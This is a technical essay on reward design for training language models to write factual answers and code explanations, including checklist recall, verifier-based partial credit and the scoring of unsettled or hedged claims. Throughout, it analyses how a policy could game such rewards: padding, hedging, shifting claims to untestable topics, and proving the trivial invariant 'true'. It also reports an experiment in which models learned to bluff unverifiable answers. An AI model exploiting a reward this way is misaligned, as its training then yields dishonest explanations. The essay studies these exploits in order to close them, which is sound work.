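KLCF is the fullest test of a checklist as a training reward, although it concerns factual writing and not code. For each answer, a checking model marks every checklist item as consistent, contradictory or missing. If $C$, $X$ and $M$ are the numbers of items with these labels, the two checklist rewards are

$$R_{\text{recall}} = \frac{C}{C+X+M} \qquad R_{\text{precision}} = \frac{C}{C+X}$$

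The second is 0 when the answer addresses no checklist item. Contradicting an item lowers recall as much as omitting it, but only contradicting it lowers precision. The scheme therefore penalizes a wrong statement about an item more than silence on it. The checking model is fairly reliable, getting 73 of 81 English test questions right.

These two rewards ignore every claim that isn't about a checklist item, so a model could fill the rest of an answer with inventions. To prevent this, Li and colleagues add a truthfulness reward, which is the average score that a trained model gives to all the claims in the answer. The full reward is

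$$R = \kappa R_{\text{recall}} + \gamma R_{\text{precision}} + \mu R_{\text{truth}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{general}} + R_{\text{length}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

where $\kappa$, $\gamma$ and $\mu$ add up to 1. $R_{\text{general}}$ comes from a model of human preferences, $R_{\text{length}}$ falls from 0 to −1 as an answer becomes too long, and $R_{\text{format}}$ is −1 if the answer lacks the required structure and 0 otherwise.

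The researchers trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model using GRPO and varied the three factual weights. The table shows results on LongWiki and LongFact, two benchmarks of long factual answers. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 chose the trained model's answer over the base model's.

| Weights (recall, checklist precision, truthfulness) | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact recall | LongFact precision | LongFact win rate |
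|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.661 | 0.435 | 0.614 | 0.685 | – |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.678 | 0.424 | 0.729 | 0.672 | 95% |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.695 | 0.490 | 0.748 | 0.689 | 96% |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.692 | 0.512 | 0.781 | 0.706 | 95% |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.681 | 0.552 | 0.776 | 0.704 | 95% |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 0.434 | 0.679 | 0.642 | 0.761 | 49% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.369 | 0.724 | 0.633 | 0.793 | 37% |

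Li and colleagues' results look more like a threshold than the steady trade-off they describe, in which more weight on truthfulness raises precision and lowers recall. On LongWiki, recall stayed between 0.68 and 0.70 for every mixture that included the recall reward and dropped to 0.43 or below without it. The row with weights 0, 1/3 and 2/3 shows that checking the accuracy of checklist items wasn't enough to keep recall up. A modest penalty for missing items seems to account for most of the gain in recall. Without the truthfulness reward, precision fell slightly below the base model's on both benchmarks, as one would expect when wrong guesses outside the checklist aren't penalized.

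The comparison with other rewards is more mixed. When the model had first been trained on another model's answers, further training on FActScore alone lowered LongWiki recall from 0.503 to 0.472, while KLCF raised it to 0.663. On LongFact, training on FActScore barely changed recall, so the paper's claim that such rewards "consistently sacrifice recall for precision" is too strong. A simpler reward, FActScore plus a reward for the number of claims, came close to KLCF on LongFact, with a recall of 0.652 against 0.668 and a precision of 0.757 against 0.783.

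These benchmarks also can't show whether KLCF taught the model to include the important facts. Their recall counts any supported claim up to a fixed number, 32 on LongWiki and 64 on LongFact. Answers grew from about 100 to about 700 tokens during training, and longer answers contain more facts of every sort. The win rates are indirect evidence that the additions were useful. Against the same starting model, KLCF won 79 percent of comparisons on LongFact and the claim-counting reward won 70 percent, but a language model judged them.

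The weights that worked for factual answers may not suit code, because they can favour an explanation that leaves out important behaviour. SHORT covers one of the four checklist items and contradicts none, so its recall is 1/4 and its precision is 1. FULL has 3/4 for both. If the truthfulness reward is the share of settled claims that are true, FULL's factual reward is 3/4 whatever the weights, while SHORT's is $1 - \tfrac{3}{4}\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the recall weight. SHORT scores higher when $\kappa$ is below 1/3. With the researchers' preferred weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, it scores 0.81 to FULL's 0.75.

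After a one-time setup, KLCF computes rewards quickly, and this advantage would carry over to code explanations. Preparing the checklists and training the reward models took about 20 hours. Computing the rewards then took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for FActScore. The programs would likewise need to be run, and their checklists drafted, only once.

### Giving behaviours different weights

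A plain count treats all omissions as equal. With an importance weight $w_i$ for each checklist entry, recall becomes

$$R_w = \frac{\sum_{i\ \text{stated correctly}} w_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose the entries for `capped_mean` have weights of 3 for skipping negatives, 2 for stopping at the limit, 3 for returning the mean and 2 for returning `None`.

| Weights | SHORT | FULL | PADDED |
|---|---|---|---|
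| Equal | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3, 2, 3, 2 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

PADDED gains nothing from its nine extra claims under either rule, because none of them matches an entry. No set of positive weights would change the order of these three explanations. FULL correctly states everything the other two do, and more. Weights matter when two explanations leave out different things.

Jafari and colleagues get their weights from a language model, which rates each reference fact from 1 to 5 for relevance and again for salience. Relevance is how directly the fact answers the question, and salience is how central it is to the topic. They rescale both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and add them:

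$$\text{imp}(f) = \alpha\,\frac{r-1}{4} + \beta\,\frac{s-1}{4}$$

Here $r$ and $s$ are the two ratings, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set their relative influence. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both set to 1, a fact rated 5 and 5 has a weight of 2, one rated 3 and 3 has a weight of 1, and one rated 1 and 1 has a weight of 0. For code, the two ratings would often differ. For example, the `None` case is peripheral to the purpose of `capped_mean` but highly relevant to someone asking how to use its result.

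They applied the measure to six models, including Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. All six are old or small. The models covered the few most important facts better than the full set. With all facts weighted equally, recall on biographies ranged from 3 to 11 percent and precision from 6 to 14 percent. The models did much better on precision than on recall in only two of the three sets of questions, though the paper states this as a general conclusion. On the third set, LongFact, three of the six models had higher recall than precision.

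The absolute figures also call for caution. Min and colleagues found a precision of 58 percent for ChatGPT on biographies from the same benchmark, so the later models' maximum of 14 percent probably reflects the retrieved documents as much as the answers. The documents didn't mention most of the claims, which counted against precision, and contradicted only a few.

On LongFact, writing more claims brought very little extra coverage. Gemini wrote 8.1 claims for every reference fact and covered 44.4 percent of the facts, with a precision of 28.6 percent. GPT-4o-mini wrote 5.2 claims per fact and covered 42.6 percent, with a precision of 38.6 percent. This is a reason for a reward to match claims to a list instead of counting them, since a count would have rewarded Gemini for extra claims that covered almost nothing new.

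### A fixed denominator in code

The system of Ma and colleagues is the closest existing case from programming. It relies on a program verifier, a tool that tries to prove that a program meets a formal specification for every possible input. The verifier divides the proof into proof obligations, such as showing that a result satisfies a stated condition or that an array index stays within bounds. The researchers sort these obligations into five categories: postconditions (what must hold when a routine ends), preconditions (what must hold when it starts), safety, loop invariants (conditions that stay true on every pass through a loop) and termination.

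Before the model writes anything, they count the obligations $N_c$ that the task leaves open in each category $c$. If the verifier later reports $e_c$ failures in that category, the score is

$$r_c = \frac{\max(0,\, N_c - e_c)}{N_c} \qquad \Omega = \frac{\sum_c w_c r_c}{\sum_c w_c}$$

with the sums running over the categories that the task contains. Suppose a task has two postconditions with weight 1 and four safety obligations with weight 0.5, and the model's program fails one postcondition. Its category scores are 0.5 and 1, and $\Omega$ is 0.67. Simply counting obligations would give 5/6, or 0.83, because the easy safety checks outnumber the postconditions. A behaviour checklist could use the same grouping, so that a function with a dozen minor branches and one return value doesn't earn most of its score from the branches.

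Fixing $N_c$ in advance removes an obvious way to cheat. If the denominator came from the submitted program, a model could add the loop invariant `true`, prove it immediately and get credit. A checklist based on the policy's own explanations would have the same weakness, because the policy could raise its recall by leaving a behaviour out of every explanation in the group. The checklist therefore has to come from the program and its runs, before the policy writes.

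The category weights also prevent a bad ranking. Ma and colleagues report that with equal weights, a program with trivial invariants and no proof of its postcondition scored about as well as one that proved the postcondition for a simple case. They didn't test how the weights affect training, but they did compare the whole graded reward with one that gives credit only for a complete proof. On a benchmark of programs in the verification language Dafny, the graded reward led to many more verified programs when the model wrote both code and proof (93.5 percent, against 71.0 percent), but made little difference when it wrote only the proof (76.7 percent, against 75.2 percent).

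The analogy with explanations is limited because a specification describes what a program should do and the verifier covers all inputs, while a checklist from traces describes what the program did on some inputs, including any bugs. Code explanations should describe this actual behaviour, since a reader of a faulty function needs to know about the fault.

### Who decides what is important

Ma and colleagues use different weights for their two tasks. When the model writes the code, postconditions have a weight of 1 and invariants 0.25. When the code is already correct and only the proof is missing, invariants have a weight of 1 and postconditions 0.5. Weights for explanations should also depend on the task. Wanner and colleagues leave the choice of weights open for factual answers and expect it to depend on users' preferences and the type of question.

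A caller, who wants to use `capped_mean` in another program, needs to know what it returns and when, while a debugger trying to find out why an average came out too low needs to know which values the function skips and where it stops. With the weights 3, 2, 3, 2, an explanation that gives only the two return cases and one that gives only the rules for skipping and stopping both have a recall of 0.5. If a caller raises the weight for `None` to 4, the first explanation scores 0.58 and the second 0.42. If a debugger instead raises the weight for the limit to 4, the scores swap. A maintainer, who has to change the function without breaking it, may also care about internals that the other two can ignore, such as the fact that `count` excludes negative values.

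When the reader is reviewing code that a model has just written, the heaviest weights should go to choices that the request left open, even if they are a small part of what the program does. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (2026) found that a plain-language description of the program's behaviour would expose 156 of 191 bugs in code from DeepSeek and 169 of 203 in code from Opus. Many of the bugs were choices of this kind, such as filtering out records that the user wanted to keep or returning a fallback value instead of reporting an error.

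A single average set of weights would serve none of these readers well. The practical solution is to name the reader in the prompt and keep a separate set of weights for each. The checklist can stay the same, because the program's behaviour doesn't depend on who is asking. People who know the code should set the weights for a sample of functions before a language model sets the rest, so that someone can measure how often the model agrees with them.

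### Omissions that mislead

Some omissions leave readers aware that they lack information, while others lead them to a false conclusion. SHORT doesn't mention a return value, so a programmer who needs it will look at the code. Suppose instead that an explanation says `capped_mean` skips negatives, stops at the limit and returns the mean of the values it counted, but leaves out the `None` case. Every claim is true, but a reader will reasonably expect a number every time, and a program that relies on getting one will fail on a list of negatives.

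Khatib and colleagues found a similar case, in which one of their mutations made a helper function return nothing instead of an item's index. GPT-4's summaries of both versions described the search for the index and didn't mention the return value. The researchers classed both summaries as accurate but not detailed enough, and distinguished them from summaries that described the wrong behaviour. However, a reader who knows the algorithm would expect the function to return the index, and would be wrong about the altered version.

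The argument for a higher penalty is that the harm resembles that of FULL's false claim about 0, because either explanation can leave a programmer with no check for `None`. Plain recall penalizes the second explanation only for one missing entry, as it would if the explanation had left the reader in doubt.

Whether an omission misleads depends on what readers assume, which a trace doesn't record. One test is to give a reader only the explanation and ask what Run B returns. An answer of "can't tell" indicates a plain gap, while a confident "a number" indicates a misleading one. This test adds another judgement, which can also be wrong.

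A large charge also creates a bad incentive, because a model can avoid it by deleting the true claim that gave the wrong impression. With the weights 3, 2, 3, 2, the misleading explanation has a recall of 0.8, and deleting its claim about the mean lowers this to 0.5. With a charge above 0.3, the model would score higher by deleting the claim, even though the reader would learn less. A charge of 0.2 ranks the versions correctly: the one that adds the `None` case scores 1.0, the misleading one 0.6 and the shortened one 0.5.

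A simpler approach is to give heavier weights in advance to behaviours readers are unlikely to expect, such as a function named for a mean sometimes returning `None` or reordering its caller's list. This needs no judgement about each explanation, and the weights stay fixed during training. It is less exact, because it penalises SHORT just as heavily for leaving out `None` even though SHORT gives no false impression of the return value. It is still the better choice for a first reward, because occasionally penalising a plain gap too heavily does less damage than relying on noisy judgements of what every explanation implies.

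## Claims that the recorded runs cannot settle

Runs A and B leave two of FULL's claims unsettled: that a string as first element raises `TypeError`, and that the author wrote `capped_mean` for sensor readings. One extra run would settle the claim about strings. The claim about sensors gets the same label, although no run can settle it. Scoring an unsettled claim therefore requires knowing why it is unsettled.

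### Why a claim stays unsettled

| Cause | Example for `capped_mean` | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tried the input | "Raises `TypeError` if the first element is a string" | One run on such a list |
| The claim covers every input | "Never returns a negative number" | One run could refute it, but only a proof could establish it |
| The claim concerns purpose, cost or design | "The author wrote it for sensor readings" | The author or the project's records |
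| The claim is too vague | "Handles unusual input gracefully" | Nothing, until someone makes it precise |
| The check failed | "Stops once it has counted `limit` values", checked against a variable called `counter` | A corrected check |

A call such as `capped_mean(["a"], 1)` supports the claim about strings by raising `TypeError`. No call can support the claim about sensors, because the program would behave identically if the author had written it for exam marks.

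Kang and colleagues found the same limit in Java comments. One generated comment said that a method accepted every compression format in a list defined elsewhere, but the developer's own comment named the only four that worked. Nothing in the method or its class showed the restriction. They conclude that errors about intent generally need outside supervision to verify. They also include references to nonexistent code in this group, such as a mention of an `addOption` method that no relevant class contained, but searching the source would settle most of those. Ungrounded context accounts for about a third of the errors in one set of code summaries, so claims that go beyond the code are common enough to matter.

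Recorded runs can partly test claims about running time. A recorder can count the lines executed for lists of 10, 100 and 1,000 elements with a large limit. The counts would be good evidence that running time grows in proportion to length, but they wouldn't prove that the pattern continues for longer lists.

A broken check is an error in the scorer and doesn't show that the explanation is wrong. For example, the traces contain a variable called `count` but none called `counter`, so a check that looks for `counter` finds nothing, even though Run A supports the claim. Kang and colleagues ignore tests that don't compile, because such tests neither pass nor fail. Checks that run and then break are more dangerous because they can be mistaken for refutations, as happened to Kang and colleagues when their test environment lacked a file. In *VeriLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train models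 on logic problems and use a proof checker that distinguishes incomplete proofs from erroneous ones. When a proof fails at test time, the model gets up to three chances to repair it. A scorer of explanations could likewise repair a broken check before assigning a verdict.

### What runs can prove and refute

Runs A and B are consistent with the claims that `capped_mean` "never returns a negative number" and "never counts more than `limit` values", so both would count as supported under the working definition. The first claim is true for ordinary numbers, because the function adds only non-negative values. The second is false, because a negative limit doesn't stop the count.

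"Skips negative values" is also a claim about every list, but it includes the condition to check, so each negative value in a run tests it directly. A bare "never" doesn't specify which inputs might break it, so one or two agreeing runs are weak evidence. Such a claim is safer left unsettled until someone has searched for a counterexample.

Random testing gives a rough measure of how thorough the search for counterexamples was. If a claim holds for 300 independently generated inputs, there is 95 percent confidence that it fails for fewer than 1 percent of the inputs from that generator. This bound does not cover inputs the generator never produces. A generator that draws only positive limits would produce no counterexample to "never counts more than `limit` values", even in a million runs.

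The asymmetry is reversed for claims that something is possible. Run B proves that the function can return `None`, but no number of runs can refute the false claim that it can return a negative number. A run can settle either kind of claim only by producing an example. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) builds its study on the same asymmetry in testing, which can reveal bugs but never rule them out.

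### When silence counts as evidence

Finding no evidence for a claim does not show that the claim is false. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had language models write encyclopedia articles from memory, then used another model to check the claims against Wikipedia and selected websites. They told the checking model to mark a claim "refuted" only if the evidence contained a statement incompatible with it. If an article claims that a school opened in 1920, a source that gives 1850 refutes the claim, but a source that gives only the school's location leaves it unsettled.

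The rule is harder to follow than it looks. A human annotator reviewed 99 of the model's verdicts, 33 of each kind, and agreed with 93.9 percent of the "insufficient evidence" verdicts, 87.9 percent of the "supported" ones and 81.8 percent of the "refuted" ones. The annotator would have marked only 24 of the 99 claims as refuted, compared with the model's 33.

A trace makes the rule easier to apply. If no recorded run meets a claim's condition, the claim is unsettled, but if one does, an event's absence from the trace can be evidence that it didn't happen. "Prints a warning for each negative value it skips" is false of `capped_mean`, because Run A skips −2 and its complete trace contains no call that prints anything. This inference works because a complete trace includes everything that happened during the run, unlike an encyclopedia, which omits most of what is true about its subject. It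 fails if the recorder doesn't capture the kind of event in question.

### Ways to score the claims that remain

Let $S$, $R$ and $U$ be the numbers of supported, refuted and unsettled claims. The simplest rule drops unsettled claims and scores $S/(S+R)$. Another gives each of them a fixed credit $c$ between 0 and 1:

$$P_c = \frac{S + cU}{S + R + U}$$

With $c = 0$, an unsettled claim counts as false. The table also shows how FULL's scores depend on which runs are available. With Run A alone, FULL's false claim about returning 0 is also unsettled.

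| Rule | Run A only | Runs A and B | A, B and a run on a string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 3/3 = 1.00 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Count as false | 3/6 = 0.50 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| Half credit | 4.5/6 = 0.75 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4.5/6 = 0.75 |

Dropping unsettled claims gives FULL a perfect score when the testing is worst. It is equivalent to scoring each unsettled claim at the explanation's precision on its settled claims, which for FULL is 3/4 with both runs. This is reasonable only if unsettled claims are as likely to be true as settled ones, and claims about rare inputs or the author's intentions may well be less reliable.

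The rule for handling unsettled claims can change a study's conclusion. For GPT-5-mini's articles on subjects that Wikipedia covers, Saeed and Razniewski report a precision of 97.1 percent with unsettled claims dropped. Of all the claims in those articles, only 68.4 percent were supported, while 30.5 percent were unsettled and 1.2 percent refuted. As the articles moved further from the starting subject, the supported share fell from 94.0 to 56.0 percent, while precision stayed between 96 and 99 percent. Saeed and Razniewski attribute the gap between precision and the supported share to missing evidence, not false statements. This can't be concluded from the figures, because nobody knows how many of the unsettled claims were false. For the subjects that Wikipedia covers, the share of true claims could be anywhere from about 68 to 99 percent.

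A more discriminating rule credits each unsettled claim with its estimated probability of being true. Suppose a model that reads the code assigns 0.95 to FULL's claim about strings and 0.05 to its claim about sensors. FULL still scores 4/6, as it does with half credit, but the incentives are better. Deleting the guess about sensors raises the score to 0.79, and deleting the correct warning about strings lowers it to 0.61. With half credit, deleting either claim raises the score to 0.70.

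Kang and colleagues derive an estimate of this kind from test results. Suppose a test based on an accurate comment passes with probability $p_1$, and one based on an inaccurate comment with the lower probability $p_2$. By Bayes' rule, each pass multiplies the odds that the comment is accurate by $p_1/p_2$, and each failure multiplies them by $(1-p_1)/(1-p_2)$. With $p_1 = 0.8$ and $p_2 = 0.6$, a pass multiplies the odds by 1.33 and a failure halves them. Taking logarithms and rescaling gives a score of

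$$n_{\text{pass}} - w\, n_{\text{fail}}, \qquad w = -\frac{\log\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_2}}{\log\frac{p_1}{p_2}}$$

so a failure here counts 2.4 times as much as a pass. (The paper prints the fraction for $w$ upside down, but its results don't depend on this because the researchers set $w$ by experiment.) The score worked best with $w$ above 10, probably because they labelled a comment inaccurate if it contained even one error. An accurate comment then scored above an inaccurate one about 67 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. These figures are for GPT-3.5 and leave out errors about intent.

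As a training reward, this score would favor an untestable comment over one that is mostly right. A comment that nobody can test has no passes and no failures, so it scores 0. With $w = 10$, a comment that passes six tests and fails one scores −4.

The remaining options are to run new inputs and to ask a second judge. Both reduce the number of unsettled claims, so the scorer can use them before applying any of these rules.

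### What each rule rewards

Suppose an explanation has $n$ claims and a score of $P_c$. Adding an unsettled claim changes the score by $(c - P_c)/(n+1)$. If an unsettled claim instead replaces a testable one that has probability $q$ of being supported, the expected score changes by $(c - q)/n$.

| Rule | Adding an unsettled claim | Replacing a testable claim with an unsettled one |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | No effect | Pays if $q$ is below the precision of the other settled claims |
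| Count as false | Lowers any score above 0 | Never pays |
| Half credit | Pays if the score is below 1/2 | Pays if $q$ is below 1/2 |

If FULL replaced its false claim about returning 0 with a second guess about the author, its score would rise from 0.75 to 1 when unsettled claims are dropped, and from 0.67 to 0.75 when they get half credit. The policy doesn't have access to the runs, but over thousands of programs it can learn which topics rarely receive a verdict and raise its reward by shifting its claims to those topics. Rewards that penalize only contradictions have the same weakness, because unsettled claims carry no penalty.

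Counting unsettled claims as false removes this incentive but rewards leaving those claims out, even when they are correct. Deleting either FULL's correct warning about strings or its guess about sensors raises its score from 0.50 to 0.60. A policy trained this way would stop mentioning purpose and would omit warnings about inputs that the test suite doesn't cover. These omissions would be worst for poorly tested programs, whose readers most need the warnings.

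Giving untestable claims half credit also rewards padding a bad explanation. An explanation with one supported claim and three refuted ones scores 0.25, and adding six untestable claims raises its score to 0.40.

### An experiment on paying for unchecked answers

Bottman and Oblomkov tested what happens when a reward gives credit for answers that the checker can't verify. Their main task is logical derivation, in which a model decides whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. In a second task, models judge whether short Python functions have bugs, and in a third, they answer school mathematics problems with the option of saying "I don't know". The work doesn't cover code explanations.

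In the derivation task, a model may claim that a conclusion follows but fail to give a valid proof. It may have botched the proof of a true conclusion or bluffed about a false one. The proof is invalid in both cases, so a reward based on the checker's result must be the same for both. FULL's unsettled claims pose the same problem, because the traces alone can't distinguish its correct warning about strings from its guess about sensors.

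The prediction comes from a simple comparison. An unchecked answer pays $b$ for certain. An answer with evidence, such as an input that exposes a bug, pays $r$ if the evidence is valid, which happens with probability $p$, and nothing otherwise. If $k$ of the $n$ answers in a GRPO group are bluffs and the rest are honest attempts, the expected advantage of a bluff is

$$\frac{n-k}{n}(b - pr)$$

Training therefore favours bluffing when $pr/b$ is below 1 and honest attempts when it is above 1. In seven experimental conditions, no run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which the researchers define as at most 20 percent honest answers. Most runs with a ratio well below 1 did collapse. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter coding model after 100 training steps.

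| $pr/b$ | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% |

The run with a ratio of 1.25 first fell to 0 percent and was still recovering when training ended. "Correct" is also the right answer for programs without bugs, so learning to give it for those programs makes the model more likely to give it for all programs. On code, honesty rises from the start only if the ratio exceeds about 2.1. At a ratio of 3, the opposite pressure is too strong, and the model calls most correct programs buggy.

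A working checker helped even at ratios slightly below 1. In the derivation task at 0.95, all four runs with the checker recovered to between 68 and 85 percent honest answers. All four control runs collapsed, although their average reward was the same at the start. The control rewarded honest attempts at random, so the model gained nothing by improving its evidence. With the checker, the share of valid evidence rose from 77 percent to about 86 percent, which brought the ratio above 1.

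The mathematics task shows the danger of penalizing errors too heavily. A correct answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0, and a wrong answer received a fixed penalty. The starting model was right 70 percent of the time, so answering should score worse on average than "I don't know" once the penalty exceeds about 2.3. At four times that penalty, the model declined to answer at least 99 percent of the problems, including every one it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

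These results come from models with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and each code condition has only one run. The researchers also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and they calculate that including it would lower the threshold for one of their models to $r = b$. Explanations are also more complicated, because one reward covers many claims. Even so, the comparison is a useful warning about fixed credit. If unsettled claims earn half credit, a policy has little reason to avoid statements about ordinary inputs that it gets right 90 percent of the time, but it has a reason to avoid edge cases that it gets right 40 percent of the time, even though those most need practice.

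### A different treatment for each cause

The credit for an unsettled claim should depend on which of the five causes left it unsettled. If no recorded run used the relevant input, the scorer should run the code on that input. Saeed and Razniewski search for evidence using only an article's subject, so that the article can't influence its own evidence. With code, an input chosen without regard to the claim will often fail to trigger the condition the claim describes, so the claim has to guide the choice. The model that writes the input should try to refute the claim, because a model that tries to illustrate "never counts more than `limit` values" will probably pick ordinary limits such as 1, 2 and 3. The scorer should then check every explanation in the GRPO group against the same enlarged set of runs, since an input chosen for one explanation may refute a claim in another.

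The same search works for claims about every input. If it finds no counterexample, the scorer can accept the claim as supported and record how many inputs the search tried. If the claim is important enough, a program verifier may be able to prove it.

A second judge is most useful for claims about purpose and design, provided it can read the project's documentation and history. With only the source code, it would have to guess about the sensors, as the policy did. Its verdicts also need to be compared with human ones. When Kang and colleagues asked GPT-3 directly whether code and comment disagreed, its answers had no statistically significant relation to the comment's accuracy. Current models are much stronger, but we still need to measure how often they are right.

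If a check still fails after repair, the scorer should drop the claim, because the policy did nothing wrong. Vague claims and unsupported guesses about purpose should cost something, though less than a false statement. One way is to count each as a fraction $\delta$ of a claim in the denominator only:

$$P_\delta = \frac{S}{S + R + \delta U}$$

With $\delta = 1/4$, FULL scores 3/4.5, or 0.67, the same as with half credit, but an unsettled claim can no longer raise the score. Adding six untestable claims to the bad explanation, which raised its score before, would now lower it from 0.25 to 0.18. The formula scores an explanation slightly higher if it leaves out a true but unsettled warning, so important warnings should be on the behaviour checklist, with a run that tests them.

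### Hedged claims

A policy can also avoid a verdict by hedging. Saeed and Razniewski's instructions for extracting claims exclude hedged language, which is sensible for measuring the accuracy of definite statements. In training, the same rule would let the policy hedge without penalty. "Probably returns 0 when it has counted nothing" would go unchecked, while FULL's unhedged version is refuted, so the policy could learn to put "probably" in front of every claim.

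The model that extracts claims has to distinguish two uses of "may", because the word isn't always a hedge. "May return `None`" means that some inputs produce `None`, which is a definite claim that Run B proves. "May be intended for sensor readings" expresses doubt about a single fact.

If runs can settle a hedged claim, the scorer should check it and adjust the stakes to the stated confidence. Bottman and Oblomkov mention earlier work that adds a Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between stated confidence and the truth, to a reward for correct answers. Let $h$ be the confidence and let $y$ be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A version rescaled so that a 50-50 guess earns nothing is

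$$1 - 4(h-y)^2$$

Suppose the scorer reads a plain statement as $h = 1$ and "probably" as $h = 0.75$.

| Wording | If true | If false |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | +1 | −3 |
| "Probably" | +0.75 | −1.25 |
| No claim | 0 | 0 |

With these numbers, a plain statement has the highest expected score when the model's confidence is above 87.5 percent. "Probably" is best between 62.5 and 87.5 percent, and silence is best below that. Readers can then use the hedging to judge how far to trust a claim. The exact thresholds depend on the convention that "probably" means 75 percent, which the prompt would have to state. The scores also add up across claims, so the model could still raise its total with easy true statements unless a filter removed them.

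Hedging a claim that no run can settle makes the explanation more honest but no more testable. "Probably intended for sensor readings" deserves a smaller penalty than FULL's version because it makes clear that this is a guess. It should still be penalized, since nothing in `capped_mean` suggests sensors. Chen and colleagues can safely reward the answer "unknown" because each of their logic problems is labeled with whether "unknown" is correct. The equivalent for code explanations is to have people mark which facts about purpose the project's files establish. The scorer could then reward "the code doesn't show what this function was written for" when that is true, and penalize it when the documentation gives the answer.

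## Combining precision and recall in one number

FULL explains two more behaviours of `capped_mean` than SHORT does, but it also makes a false statement. To rank the two with a reward, we have to decide how many correctly explained behaviours one false statement cancels. This number is explicit in some rules for combining precision and recall and implicit in the formulas of others. To keep the comparison simple, the calculations below drop unsettled claims, which leaves FULL with three supported claims and one refuted claim.

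### Five rules and their scores

Let $P$ be precision, $\text{Rec}$ recall, $S$ the number of supported claims and $R$ the number of refuted ones. The simplest rule is a weighted sum:

$$\lambda P + (1-\lambda)\,\text{Rec}$$

One way to combine precision and recall is to take their weighted average. Li and colleagues use a version with more terms. Its weakness is that an explanation can get full credit for precision however little it covers. For a file parser with thirty behaviours worth mentioning, an explanation that makes a single true claim has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/30, so it scores 0.52 with equal weights.

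The F-beta score is high only if precision and recall are both high:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\cdot\text{Rec}}{\beta^2 P + \text{Rec}}$$

A $\beta$ below 1 gives more weight to precision, and a $\beta$ above 1 gives more weight to recall. With $\beta = 1$ the score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The single claim about the parser has an F1 of 0.06. If precision and recall are both 0, the formula gives 0/0. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025), which scores texts against a fixed list of claims, sets F1 to 0 whenever a text has no supported claim.

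A penalty count is a sum of points rather than a share. Each supported claim adds 1 point and each refuted claim subtracts $w$ points, so the score is $S - wR$.

An all-or-nothing reward is 1 if the checker finds no error in the whole explanation and 0 otherwise. *Only Say What You Know* describes a version in which an answer passes if no evidence contradicts it. A stricter version requires support for every claim. SHORT with an added guess about sensor readings would pass the first version but fail the stricter one. An explanation with no claims passes both, so the scorer needs a separate rule against empty answers.

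A floor rewards recall only if precision reaches a minimum $f$, and otherwise gives a reward of 0. In *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025) apply a floor to F1 instead. They trained a model to write clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The reward was F1 rescaled to run from 0 to 10, except that any note with an F1 below 0.6 got 0. Under this rule, SHORT and PADDED would get 0 and FULL would get 7.5.

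| Rule | SHORT | FULL | PADDED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| F1 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| F-beta, $\beta = 0.25$ | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Penalty count, $w = 1$ | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Penalty count, $w = 10$ | 1 | −7 | 10 |
| All-or-nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Recall above a precision floor of 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Recall above a precision floor of 0.9 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

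FULL has an F-beta score of 0.75 for any $\beta$ because its precision and recall are equal. SHORT has the same score when $0.25(1+\beta^2) = 0.75(\beta^2+0.25)$, which gives $\beta^2 = 1/8$, so it scores higher than FULL when $\beta$ is below about 0.35. SHORT also ranks above FULL in a weighted sum when precision has more than 2/3 of the weight, in a penalty count when $w$ exceeds 2, and under a floor higher than 0.75.

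PADDED never scores below SHORT, because none of these rules subtracts anything for true but unnecessary claims. Most of the rules score the two equally, so they neither encourage nor discourage padding. The penalty count does encourage it. In a GRPO group of these three explanations, with $w = 10$, PADDED has an advantage of about 1.2, SHORT about 0 and FULL about −1.2.

### How sure a model must be before it adds a claim

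Rules that agree about SHORT and FULL can still teach a model different habits. Suppose the policy could add a claim about a checklist behaviour it hasn't covered yet, and the claim has probability $q$ of being true. Under the penalty count, the claim earns 1 point with probability $q$ and loses $w$ points with probability $1-q$. It raises the expected score if

$$q > \frac{w}{1+w}$$

The policy's confidence therefore has to exceed 50 percent when $w$ is 1, 75 percent when $w$ is 3 and 91 percent when $w$ is 10. Single-answer tests can use the same relation. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) studies instructions that tell a model to answer only above a stated confidence $t$, and pairs each with a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. It takes one instruction from a 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues and corrects the arithmetic. The preprint combined a 75 percent threshold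 with a 2-point penalty, but that penalty corresponds to a threshold of 67 percent.

F1 gives a threshold that moves. Let the checklist have $K$ entries of equal weight, and let each of the explanation's $n$ claims concern a different entry, so that every true claim covers one new behaviour. Precision is then $S/n$ and recall $S/K$, which makes F1 equal to $2S/(n+K)$. Adding the claim changes the expected F1 to $2(S+q)/(n+K+1)$, an improvement if

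$$q > \frac{S}{n+K} = \frac{F_1}{2}$$

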